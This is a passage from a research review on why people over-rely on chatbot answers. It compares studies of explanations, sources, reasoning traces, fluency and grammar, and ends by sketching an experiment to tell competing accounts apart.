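| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study. The wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Much of the agreement with wrong answers therefore did not come from reliance on Theta, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages.

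Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases. Studies of earlier decision aids had often found the same pattern. In the invented 100-answer example, the polished style similarly made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it explained the wrong answer. People were also more confident in their final answers when Theta explained its answer, whether it was right or wrong. In ordinary use, a follow-up question might expose the error, so an explanation could do harm beyond what the agreement rates measure.

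Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, so they helped people tell the two apart. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who opened them had a good chance of finding the right answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Even when they clicked, they mostly ended up with Theta's wrong answer. Careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the source might not account for the whole difference.

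When a wrong answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 68.2% to 76.9%. An explanation may make a link seem less worth opening, which would fit the effort account. People clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Most chatbot answers outside experiments include no links. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The second figure may be too low because the saved records do not include every source that users saw on screen. Even so, users often see a claim that evidence exists without an easy way to inspect it.

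Telling people about an answer's sources can help them judge it, even if they don't read the sources. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers two answers, one better researched than the other, and asked which they trusted more. Workers chose the better-researched answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. They often preferred the other one because it was clearer, more detailed or more practical. After the researchers added truthful notes on the answers' sources or coverage, workers chose the better-researched answer in 165 of 300 comparisons.

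The result is encouraging, but the notes made the choice fairly easy. One of them said that the worse answer had "no traceable origin". The study also had only 21 workers, six of whom supplied 60% of the comparisons. A real chatbot would have to identify its own weak answers before it could add such a note.

### Contradictions in an explanation

An explanation can also help readers catch an error. In the Theta experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, a share of just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

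The contradictions had arisen by accident on three questions, so those questions might explain the difference. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, ran a better-controlled version with 604 people, pairing both right and wrong answers with either consistent or contradictory explanations. People agreed with about 85% of answers with consistent explanations and 62% of those with contradictory ones. Whether the answer was right had no clear effect.

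A drop of 23 points means that many people read the explanations closely enough to notice something wrong, so superficial reading can't fully explain overreliance. But people still agreed with self-contradictory answers more often than chance, which would be 50% on these two-option questions.

Noticing contradictions helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if contradictions are more common in wrong answers. That was true in the Theta experiment, where none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. In the later experiment, contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, so anyone who rejected every contradictory answer would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones.

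The people who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers, but the video barely changed how often they agreed overall. It seems to have made them more alert to visible faults, which suggests that people's beliefs about chatbots affect how they read an explanation.

### Written reasons and highlighted words

A tutoring experiment compared explanations that took people about the same time to use but affected their reliance differently. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and 80% of the labels participants saw were right.

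Some labels came with written reasoning, and others with highlighting on the words that GPT-4 classified as good praise. The table combines the paper's averages for tutors and non-tutors, except for the times, which are approximate and exclude extremely slow responses.

| What accompanied the label | Wrong labels followed | Right labels rejected | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 17% | 6 seconds |
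| Written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 11 seconds |
| Highlighting | 72% | 15% | 12 seconds |

Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation improved people's overall accuracy.

Written reasons and highlighting each took people about five extra seconds, so the time spent on an explanation cannot by itself account for the increase in reliance. More likely, the written reasons gave people an argument for accepting the label, whereas highlighting pointed to the tutor's words and left people to judge them. This fits the authority account, since written reasons appear to show knowledge of teaching. It also fits the fluency account if the reasons made the label easier to understand.

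Highlighting did not reduce overreliance here, although it did in the largest mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested, where errors were easy to see. Only someone who already knows what good praise is would notice that a highlight on "good job" is wrong.

Expertise offered some protection, but perhaps less when the AI's label came with written reasoning. With the label alone, tutors followed 66% of the wrong labels and non-tutors followed 76%. With written reasoning, the figures were 75% and 80%, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. This loss of protection would be worrying if real, but it may be chance, because each person saw only four wrong labels of each type. People who saw no AI label got 53% of the same items wrong, so many of the errors the study counts as overreliance would have happened without the AI.

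### Reasoning traces

Some chatbots also show a reasoning trace, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer, or a summary of that text. A trace can run to hundreds of words, with false starts and revisions. Other research has found that a trace is not always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, though it may look like one.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning traces help people judge answers they cannot check. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

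There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

The paper's main measure is "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This is different from the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is what overreliance means here, but one can be worked out from the other:

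wrong answers accepted = share of all answers accepted × false trust / share of all answers that are wrong

People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all answers, and 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so they accepted about 54% of the wrong ones (0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5). The paper also reports this rate directly for each group.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
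|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers no more often. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but these figures do not support that conclusion for traces. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as large with traces as with arguments on both sides, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly, yet the paper describes arguments on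 both sides as the only format that truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The figures do not firmly establish that traces help, either. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The rise in right answers accepted with traces is only just larger than that, and none of the differences in wrong answers accepted comes close to it.

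The claim about persuasion fits better when people felt that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said this of 56.5% of the traces, and accepted 86.7% of the answers in those cases. The paper's other figures imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones, so they barely told the two apart. When they felt that the trace had not helped, they distinguished them better, accepting about 22% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones.

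This does not show that the feeling of understanding caused people to accept an answer. Someone who had already decided the answer was right might judge its reasoning more generously. The wording may also matter, since Park and colleagues found that a confident tone made people less likely to report errors in the reasoning.

Biswas and Lin studied real conversations and found that when an answer came with a visible trace, people seeking information were more likely to challenge the answer than to ask for evidence, possibly because traces give them something specific to dispute. But only certain models' traces were saved, and the study did not establish whether the challenges were justified, so the finding is weak evidence that traces help people catch errors.

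### One-sided and two-sided explanations

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 58.0% of wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. They also accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided explanation, 67.7% compared with 74.0%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widened by only about 5 points, so most of the effect, if it is real, was to make people less accepting in general.

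Readers probably relied less on right answers because the model had to argue against those too. The case against one correct answer to a calculus problem consists mostly of mistakes that someone might have made, such as a slip in a standard method. A reader who knows calculus can see that no such slip occurred, but other readers learn only that something might be wrong, so the long argument tells them little more than a hedge would.

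*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, judged whether difficult claims were true. When GPT-3.5 gave a wrong verdict on a claim and explained it, people who read the explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim and 54% for people who read passages from Wikipedia. The difference between 35% and 49% combines the effects of the explanation and the model's verdict, because people who saw only the claim got neither.

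Giving people arguments on both sides significantly reduced overreliance, but overall they were no more accurate than people who read the passages. They also did not see the model's own verdict, so the benefit may have come from having no single answer to defer to rather than from seeing the opposing argument. Palod and colleagues kept the answer visible in every group, which makes their comparison cleaner, but it is still too small to be conclusive.

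People spent about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and about one minute with the one-sided explanations. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% with passages and 74% with explanations, because GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time. A person in a hurry could reasonably choose the explanation, as the effort account predicts, and would lose accuracy mainly when the model was wrong.

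### Why length is an awkward test of fluency

Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed long explanations more than short ones, even though reading 115 words takes far more work than reading 9. This suggests that people don't judge an answer by how easy the whole text is to read.

The authority account explains this more simply. A long explanation makes the writer seem knowledgeable, and it can suggest that the writer took care over the answer. The effort account also fits, because an answer that seems carefully worked out seems to need less checking. A long explanation may also contain more claims, which would take longer to check.

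Even people who barely read a text could take its length as a sign of expertise. In the Theta experiment, one explanation was about 80 words long, which a typical adult would take around 20 seconds to read. Yet when answers came without sources, adding an explanation increased the average time people spent by only 2 seconds for right answers and 10 seconds for wrong ones. Some people probably skimmed, and others may have read the explanation and then spent less time thinking for themselves.

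A defender of the fluency account can reply that experiments should measure how easily people take in the answer itself, rather than how easily they read the whole text. To someone who has forgotten their school physics, "velocity" is just a word on a list of options. After reading that the two carts stick together and move as one, that person can see why the carts have the same velocity. The explanation takes effort to read, but it makes the answer easier to grasp because the relevant ideas are already in mind, which is called conceptual fluency.

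The reply is plausible, and the results on reasoning traces partly support it. People accepted far more answers when they felt that a trace had helped them understand. But the differences between the groups in Palod and colleagues' study fit it less well. People found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, yet they accepted about the same share of answers in both groups (66.0% and 64.5%). If a feeling of understanding were the main cause of acceptance, people should have accepted many more answers in the group with one-sided explanations. The comparison is imperfect, because understanding how a model reached an answer is not quite the same as finding the answer easy to grasp.

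Research on persuasion also suggests that a text need not be simple to be convincing. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had either a chatbot or a paid human try to persuade people to choose a particular quiz answer. When the answer was wrong, people chose it 45.7% of the time after chatting with the chatbot and 35.4% after chatting with a human. The researchers suggest that the chatbot was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction, and they describe its style as sophisticated. Neither quality makes a text easier to read, but the study can't rule out fluency as a cause because a chatbot's messages differ from a person's in too many ways.

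The reply also means the fluency account can explain either a rise or a fall in belief, so experiments on length cannot test it unless they measure how easy the answer feels to read as well as how long it is. Rewording an explanation while keeping its reasons and roughly its length avoids much of the problem, because it changes how hard the text is to read but not how much support it offers.

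## Experiments on ease of reading in machine-written text

To test directly whether fluency causes overreliance, researchers could show people the same wrong answer in two wordings, one easy to read and one awkward. They would keep the stated certainty and the source the same and count how many people accepted each version. Nobody appears to have published such a test with a chatbot. The closest experiments varied grammar, translation quality or the speed at which text appeared, but most of them also changed something else or asked for ratings instead of decisions.

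### How easy machine-written text is to read

Chatbot prose may be harder to read than people assume. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that articles by language models scored as harder to read than human ones. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who compared human and machine texts in pairs found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time.

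*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares estimated reading times for 496 human articles and rewrites of them by language models. The rewrites took slightly less time in total because they were shorter, but more time per word because they used longer and rarer words. Their wording was also more predictable, which made up for only part of the extra effort.

Many studies measure readability with the Flesch reading ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text:

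reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

The sentence "You have to give 30 days' notice" scores about 91 on the Flesch Reading Ease formula. "Notice days' 30 give to have you" gets the same score because the formula ignores word order. The formula measures how simple a text is, not whether it is grammatical. Chatbot text is nearly always grammatical, but it can still score low because it isn't always simple.

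Simpler wording can also help readers understand. In a Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), people who read texts simplified by a language model scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions than people who read the originals, and they found the texts easier. Someone who understands an answer better is more likely to notice a mistake in it, so simpler wording could reduce overreliance, as the effort account predicts.

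### Clumsy translations and smooth mistakes

Machine translation researchers distinguish fluency, how natural the output sounds, from adequacy, how well it keeps the original meaning. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so nobody could have spotted the mistake without knowing the original. A wrong date in a chatbot's answer is similar, because readers can't detect it from the text alone.

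Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested whether clumsy wording or wrong meaning reduces trust in a translation system more. They showed 89 people five machine translations of news passages, one at a time. People rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then rated both again after seeing a human translation of the same passage. Everyone saw the same good translations except for the fourth, which was also good for one group, clumsy but roughly accurate for another, and smooth but wrong in meaning for the third.

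The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The smooth but misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to reduce trust more, because people would feel deceived when they saw the human version. But trust in that translation was 3.00 before the human version appeared and 3.11 afterwards. The researchers did not check whether people noticed that the two versions disagreed.

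The clumsy translation was also very hard to understand. Half of the people who had understood all the good translations picked the wrong summary of this one. People can reasonably lose trust in a translator whose output they can't understand, even if they don't mistake easy reading for truth.

For the question of overreliance, the design also lacks a group:

| | Roughly right meaning | Wrong meaning |
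|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Tested | Tested |
| Clumsy | Tested | Not tested |

The pilot study shows that clumsy wording lowers trust in a roughly correct translation, but not that it would have further lowered trust in a misleading one. To find out whether smooth wording makes people accept errors, researchers would have to compare the smooth and clumsy versions of the misleading translation.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested whether people notice lost meaning when the original is on the screen. Their 306 participants rated English texts that a system had supposedly translated into Chinese and back. In one version, ChatGPT had reworded the original to make it easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored some of the content lost in the rewording.

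For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher than the easier one on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words, the ratings differed by only 0.02 points, even though the easier version had lost much more of the original. The easier version was not rated higher for either kind of text, which is evidence against a strong preference for ease. But with the difficult passages, ease may have made up for the lost content, or people may have been unable to compare the versions with the original. These explanations cannot be distinguished using a single rating of overall quality. The researchers also tested the two versions in separate periods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

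### Grammar and spelling mistakes

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closest to testing bad grammar in chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 write several answers to each of 40 general questions, including correct answers, answers with factual errors, and answers imitating English learners who make spelling or grammar mistakes. Then 377 crowd workers and 20 experts with at least a master's degree compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or called a tie.

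Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A tie counts as half a win. The table gives the ratings for answers of about 100 words.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
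| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

Crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors about as highly as correct answers with bad grammar. One of the answers with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The ratings were 10 points apart, which gives the higher-rated group an expected score of 51% against the other (50% would mean no preference). Experts strongly preferred the correct answers with bad grammar, which had an expected score of 78% against those with major errors.

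These ratings measure which answers people preferred rather than which they believed, but Wu and Aji also asked people to compare the answers on accuracy alone. Well-written answers had an expected score of about 56% among crowd workers and 65% among experts against answers with grammar mistakes, even though neither version contained factual errors. Bad grammar may therefore make a true answer seem slightly less accurate.

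The evidence is weak, however, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately and the versions did not make exactly the same claims. In the published example about stress, the correct answer recommends a support system, while the one with grammar mistakes recommends avoiding caffeine, alcohol and nicotine. The crowd workers also hardly seemed to notice the bad grammar. When they compared the answers on language alone, the well-written ones again had an expected score of only about 56%.

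Wu and Aji's results suggest that bad grammar makes people undervalue good answers, which could lead to underreliance. Good grammar might also make people overvalue bad answers, but Wu and Aji, like Martindale and Carpuat, did not test text that was both clumsy and wrong.

### The speed and order in which text appears

Experimenters can change how text appears on the screen without changing its claims. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing stories and business documents with an AI tool that continued their text. The continuations appeared one character at a time, in one of five styles. Three styles differed in speed, with slow text appearing at 160 words per minute, medium at 600 and fast at 6,000. The other two used the medium speed but showed the characters in backwards or random order. The researchers paired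 texts and styles at random, and the finished text was normal in every case.

People gave ratings from −2 to 2:

| How the text appeared | Comfortable to read | Quality of the text | Trustworthiness of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Random | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

People found medium speed the most comfortable and also rated the text itself slightly higher at that speed. The researchers had predicted that speed would not affect quality ratings, since the words were the same. The result fits the fluency account, because people seem to have judged the text partly by how comfortable it was to read. But quality ratings at medium speed were only 0.06 points higher than at slow speed and 0.14 points higher than at fast speed, and trust did not differ significantly between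 the three speeds.

Backwards and random order lowered trust more, but they also made the tool look broken. One participant wrote that it "almost even seemed like it was erroring". Another said slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", and so suggested an accurate response. These comments fit the authority account better than the fluency account.

The study is only indirectly relevant to overreliance. People rated the tool's trustworthiness, but the texts were stories, emails and brochures, so there was no answer to accept or reject.

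### Readability and persuasion

Researchers can also measure how readable a chatbot's answers are and test whether the more readable ones persuade people more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) did this as a side analysis in an experiment with 407 people. Participants read that experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project in a fictional city. They decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

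The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied its style. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, and the tailored version used analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. Both changes also made the answers easier to read. The last column of the table shows how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 0–100 scale.

| Assistant's style | Reading ease | Words per answer | Fall in confidence |
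|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26 | 98 | 11.5 |
| Tailored | 40 | 119 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 34 | 98 | 4.0 |
| Warm and tailored | 44 | 119 | 8.2 |

The plain answers were the hardest to read, scoring as very difficult on Flesch's scale, yet they reduced confidence in the experts the most. When Yazan and colleagues added readability and length to their statistical model, neither predicted the change in confidence. People's decisions did not clearly depend on style either. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they had.

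This is evidence against a large effect of readability, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Readability changed together with warmth and tailoring, so the model cannot separate their effects. For example, if the emojis and praise put people off, they could have hidden a benefit from easier wording. Within each of the four groups, where style was constant, readability was not significantly related to confidence or decisions. But readability varied much less within groups than between them, which makes an effect hard to detect. Because the budget question had no right answer, the experiment could not measure overreliance.

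A related experiment by the same researchers did include wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often when its tone was warm. But the experiment varied tone, not ease of reading. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which a conversational format made information seem more credible than static text and made inaccuracies harder to detect. However, a conversation also seems to come from a different kind of source than an encyclopedia article does, so the change in presentation may not fully explain the result.

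*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people were somewhat less likely to mark an answer as containing errors when they found it more complex. The fluency account predicts the opposite, because harder text should arouse more suspicion. The effort account explains the finding better, because errors in a complicated answer take more work to find. But complex answers may also have sounded more expert, and the link with complexity was weaker than the link with assertive wording.

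### The "fluency trap"

Two papers from 2026 describe a "fluency trap", but neither varied fluency. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for people's tendency to trust polished falsehoods. Its 81 participants rated short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, and others contained inventions such as an Emperor Xianmu of the Hua Dynasty. The researchers matched the true and false summaries in length, tone and scholarly style.

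When the summaries had no label, people rated the false ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). This shows that people could not reliably tell the true summaries from the false ones. Zhang and colleagues say it confirms the fluency trap, but it does not show why people could not tell them apart.

Every summary in the study was fluent, so the result doesn't show whether fluency affected the 6.28 rating that people gave the false ones. The researchers would have needed to test clumsy versions of the false summaries too to find out. If people had rated those at 3, fluency would have mattered a great deal, whereas another 6.28 would have meant that it made no difference.

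Another, simpler explanation is that participants knew too little to spot the false claims. The researchers excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, and someone who knows little about ancient China cannot tell that the Hua Dynasty is invented, however the sentence is worded. It is reasonable for such a person to rate a plausible text they cannot check slightly above the middle of the scale.

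The comparison has two further problems. First, among the summaries shown without labels, the false ones were about silk and matcha, while the true one was about quantum computing. People may have found quantum computing harder to believe, which would have hidden some ability to spot falsehoods. Second, a p-value of .43 does not show that the ratings were equal. Based on the published figures, true summaries could plausibly be rated anywhere from about 1.8 points lower than false ones to about 0.8 points higher.

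Some participants said they had judged by style, including one who went by "how the text was worded and flowed". This is a reason to test whether style affects judgement, but people's accounts of their own judgements are often unreliable. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, for example, participants said they had relied on linked sources far more often than they opened them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a panel showing how many of a summary's claims had been verified. With the panel, the average rating was 8.08 for true summaries and 3.93 for false ones. The researchers made sure the panel was always right, so it practically gave people the answer. Still, people readily gave well-written false summaries lower ratings when they had something better than style to judge by.

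Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, use "fluency trap" differently, to mean mistaking a machine's writing for a person's. In their study, 154 people gave 918 ratings of news fragments. GPT-4's text averaged 0.20 on a scale where lower scores mean more human-like, and the next most human-like model's text averaged 0.44.

But people can believe a text they know a machine wrote, or doubt one they think a person wrote. Loth and colleagues also asked how legitimate the fragments seemed and found no significant difference between human and machine writing. They did not measure how fluent the texts were, so they cannot tell whether fluency made GPT-4's writing seem human. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47, which would be surprising if fluency were the main cause. The researchers call for experiments that vary features of a text while keeping its content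 the same.

### Bad grammar as a sign of an incompetent source

Even a study with the missing combination of clumsy wording and a wrong answer would be hard to interpret if it used bad grammar. Grammar mistakes make a text harder to read, but they also suggest that its source is careless or incompetent. If people then rejected more wrong answers, they might have done so because the source seemed less authoritative rather than because the text was harder to read.

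People seem to treat grammar as a sign of quality. In a survey reported in *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions* (2021), respondents said that correct grammar and good responses did more to make them trust a chatbot than friendliness or an avatar. This may be sensible, because a translation system that cannot form a sentence may well have got the meaning wrong too. The people in Martindale and Carpuat's study therefore had good reason to trust such a system less.

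Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the fluency trap also relies partly on authority. They argue that polished prose used to take education and careful editing, so readers learned to treat it as a sign of competence, and that generative AI has made it almost effortless to produce. A reader who reasons this way is judging the writer's ability, as in the authority account, although Zhang and colleagues also appeal to processing fluency.

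A spelling mistake such as "whenevr" makes the writer look careless but hardly slows the reader. Changing the speed of text does roughly the opposite, since it can make reading less comfortable without making the writer look ignorant. Trust fell sharply after the clumsy translation but barely differed between the three text speeds, as the authority account would predict. The comparison is loose, because the clumsy translation was also much harder to understand than text at an awkward speed.

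After the clumsy translation, people saw one more good translation, and their trust in the system returned to its earlier level. This fits less well with an explanation based on authority, because if people had concluded that the system was incompetent, one good result should not have restored their trust. They may have been rating mainly the text in front of them.

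## How an experiment could tell the accounts apart

Nobody appears to have tested effort, authority, anchoring and fluency against each other in one experiment with chatbot answers. Such a test is feasible, but it would need more participants than most studies so far have had and would have to avoid some problems those studies share.

### Problems with the existing designs

Hedges and explanations both change the content of an answer as well as its style.

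*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of puzzle and found that how much the content of an explanation helps depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people worked out the missing panel in a visual pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation (written for some puzzles, a heatmap for others), and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

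In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Among people who also saw explanations written by a language model, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Persuasive style alone would not help people correct errors, so the explanations probably contained something useful. Each group had only 20 people, but overall accuracy was much higher with the explanations, at 72.5% compared with 48.5%.

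Showing the answer before the explanation separates the effects of the two. To separate the effect of the explanation's style from that of its content, an experiment would also need two versions of the explanation that make the same claims in different styles.

Few experimenters have measured ease of reading, even when they expect it to matter. Kim and colleagues, for example, mention the fluency of chatbot answers as a reason to expect more overreliance, but did not compare easy-to-read text with text that was harder to read.

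### Error rates in the laboratory and in use

In many of these experiments, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. For example, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people right and wrong advice equally often to see how they reacted to each. The researchers point out that this mix does not reflect how well the model performs in practice.

People who ask current chatbots ordinary questions see far fewer errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major false claim in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers to real requests, and in 4.8% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% in five subject areas, including law and finance, when the model could search the web.

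Comparable figures for newer models are harder to find. The sections on factual errors in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, where OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher than usual.

Harder questions produce more errors. The AI company Oumi used 4,326 searches to test the AI summaries that Google shows above its results. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The searches came from a test that deliberately includes questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and Google objects that they do not resemble people's usual searches.

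The error rate matters because it changes how much reliance is sensible. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and cannot check them, should accept an answer if

(1 − e) × B > e × H

where e is the share of answers that are wrong, B is the benefit of accepting a right answer and H is the harm from accepting a wrong one. If half the answers are wrong, accepting them makes sense only when B is larger than H. If 5% are wrong, accepting them all makes sense unless a wrong answer does at least 19 times as much harm as a right one does good.

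Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. For the tenant with the 20-page lease, a check was worth $45 when she thought there was a 5% chance of an error, and it would be worth $450 at 50%. So people who bring their everyday habits into a laboratory may accept many wrong answers because they expect few errors, regardless of how the answers are written.

Participants may change how much they rely on a chatbot if they notice errors during the session. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregisters the prediction that people will bid less money for an AI's help after seeing it make more errors, especially on easy tasks. It cites Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people judged a model to be less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. An experiment on wording should therefore use equally difficult questions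 in every version and give no feedback until the end.

### Four versions of each answer

The core of the design is to write every answer in four versions, which differ in ease of reading and expressed confidence but make the same claim in the same number of words:

| | Easy to read | Awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | It is certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1871. | That 1871 was when the Suez Canal opened is certain. |
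| Hedged | It is possible that the Suez Canal opened in 1871. | That 1871 was when the Suez Canal opened is possible. |

The awkward sentences are grammatical so that the chatbot doesn't also look incompetent. To keep the length equal, the confident version uses a strengthener instead of a plain statement. This choice should matter little, since people rely on strengthened and plain statements about equally. The answers in the actual experiment would need to be perhaps 60 words long, because one awkward sentence hardly slows anyone down.

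Each person would see 40 answers, four of them wrong, which is close to the error rate Oumi found. Another group would see the same kinds of answers with half of them wrong, the usual rate in laboratory studies, to test whether the error rate changes the results. A third group would answer the questions without a chatbot, to show how often people give the same wrong answers on their own.

### One switch for each account

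The experimenters would then add a condition for each account that should weaken the effect it describes.

To test the effort account, the experiment would give some people a long document containing the correct answer and others the same document with the relevant sentence marked. The document has to settle the question, which the pages that real answers link to often do not. In Oumi's February test, the pages Google linked to did not fully support 56% of its correct answers.

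**Authority.** The experimenters would tell some people that the chatbot had answered 95 of 100 similar questions correctly, and others that it had answered 60. To avoid lying, they could use two real chatbots with these records and pick questions to which both gave the same answer. A poor record also makes checking more worthwhile, so some questions should come with no document to check. If the record still affects how often people accept the answers to those questions, saved effort cannot be the reason.

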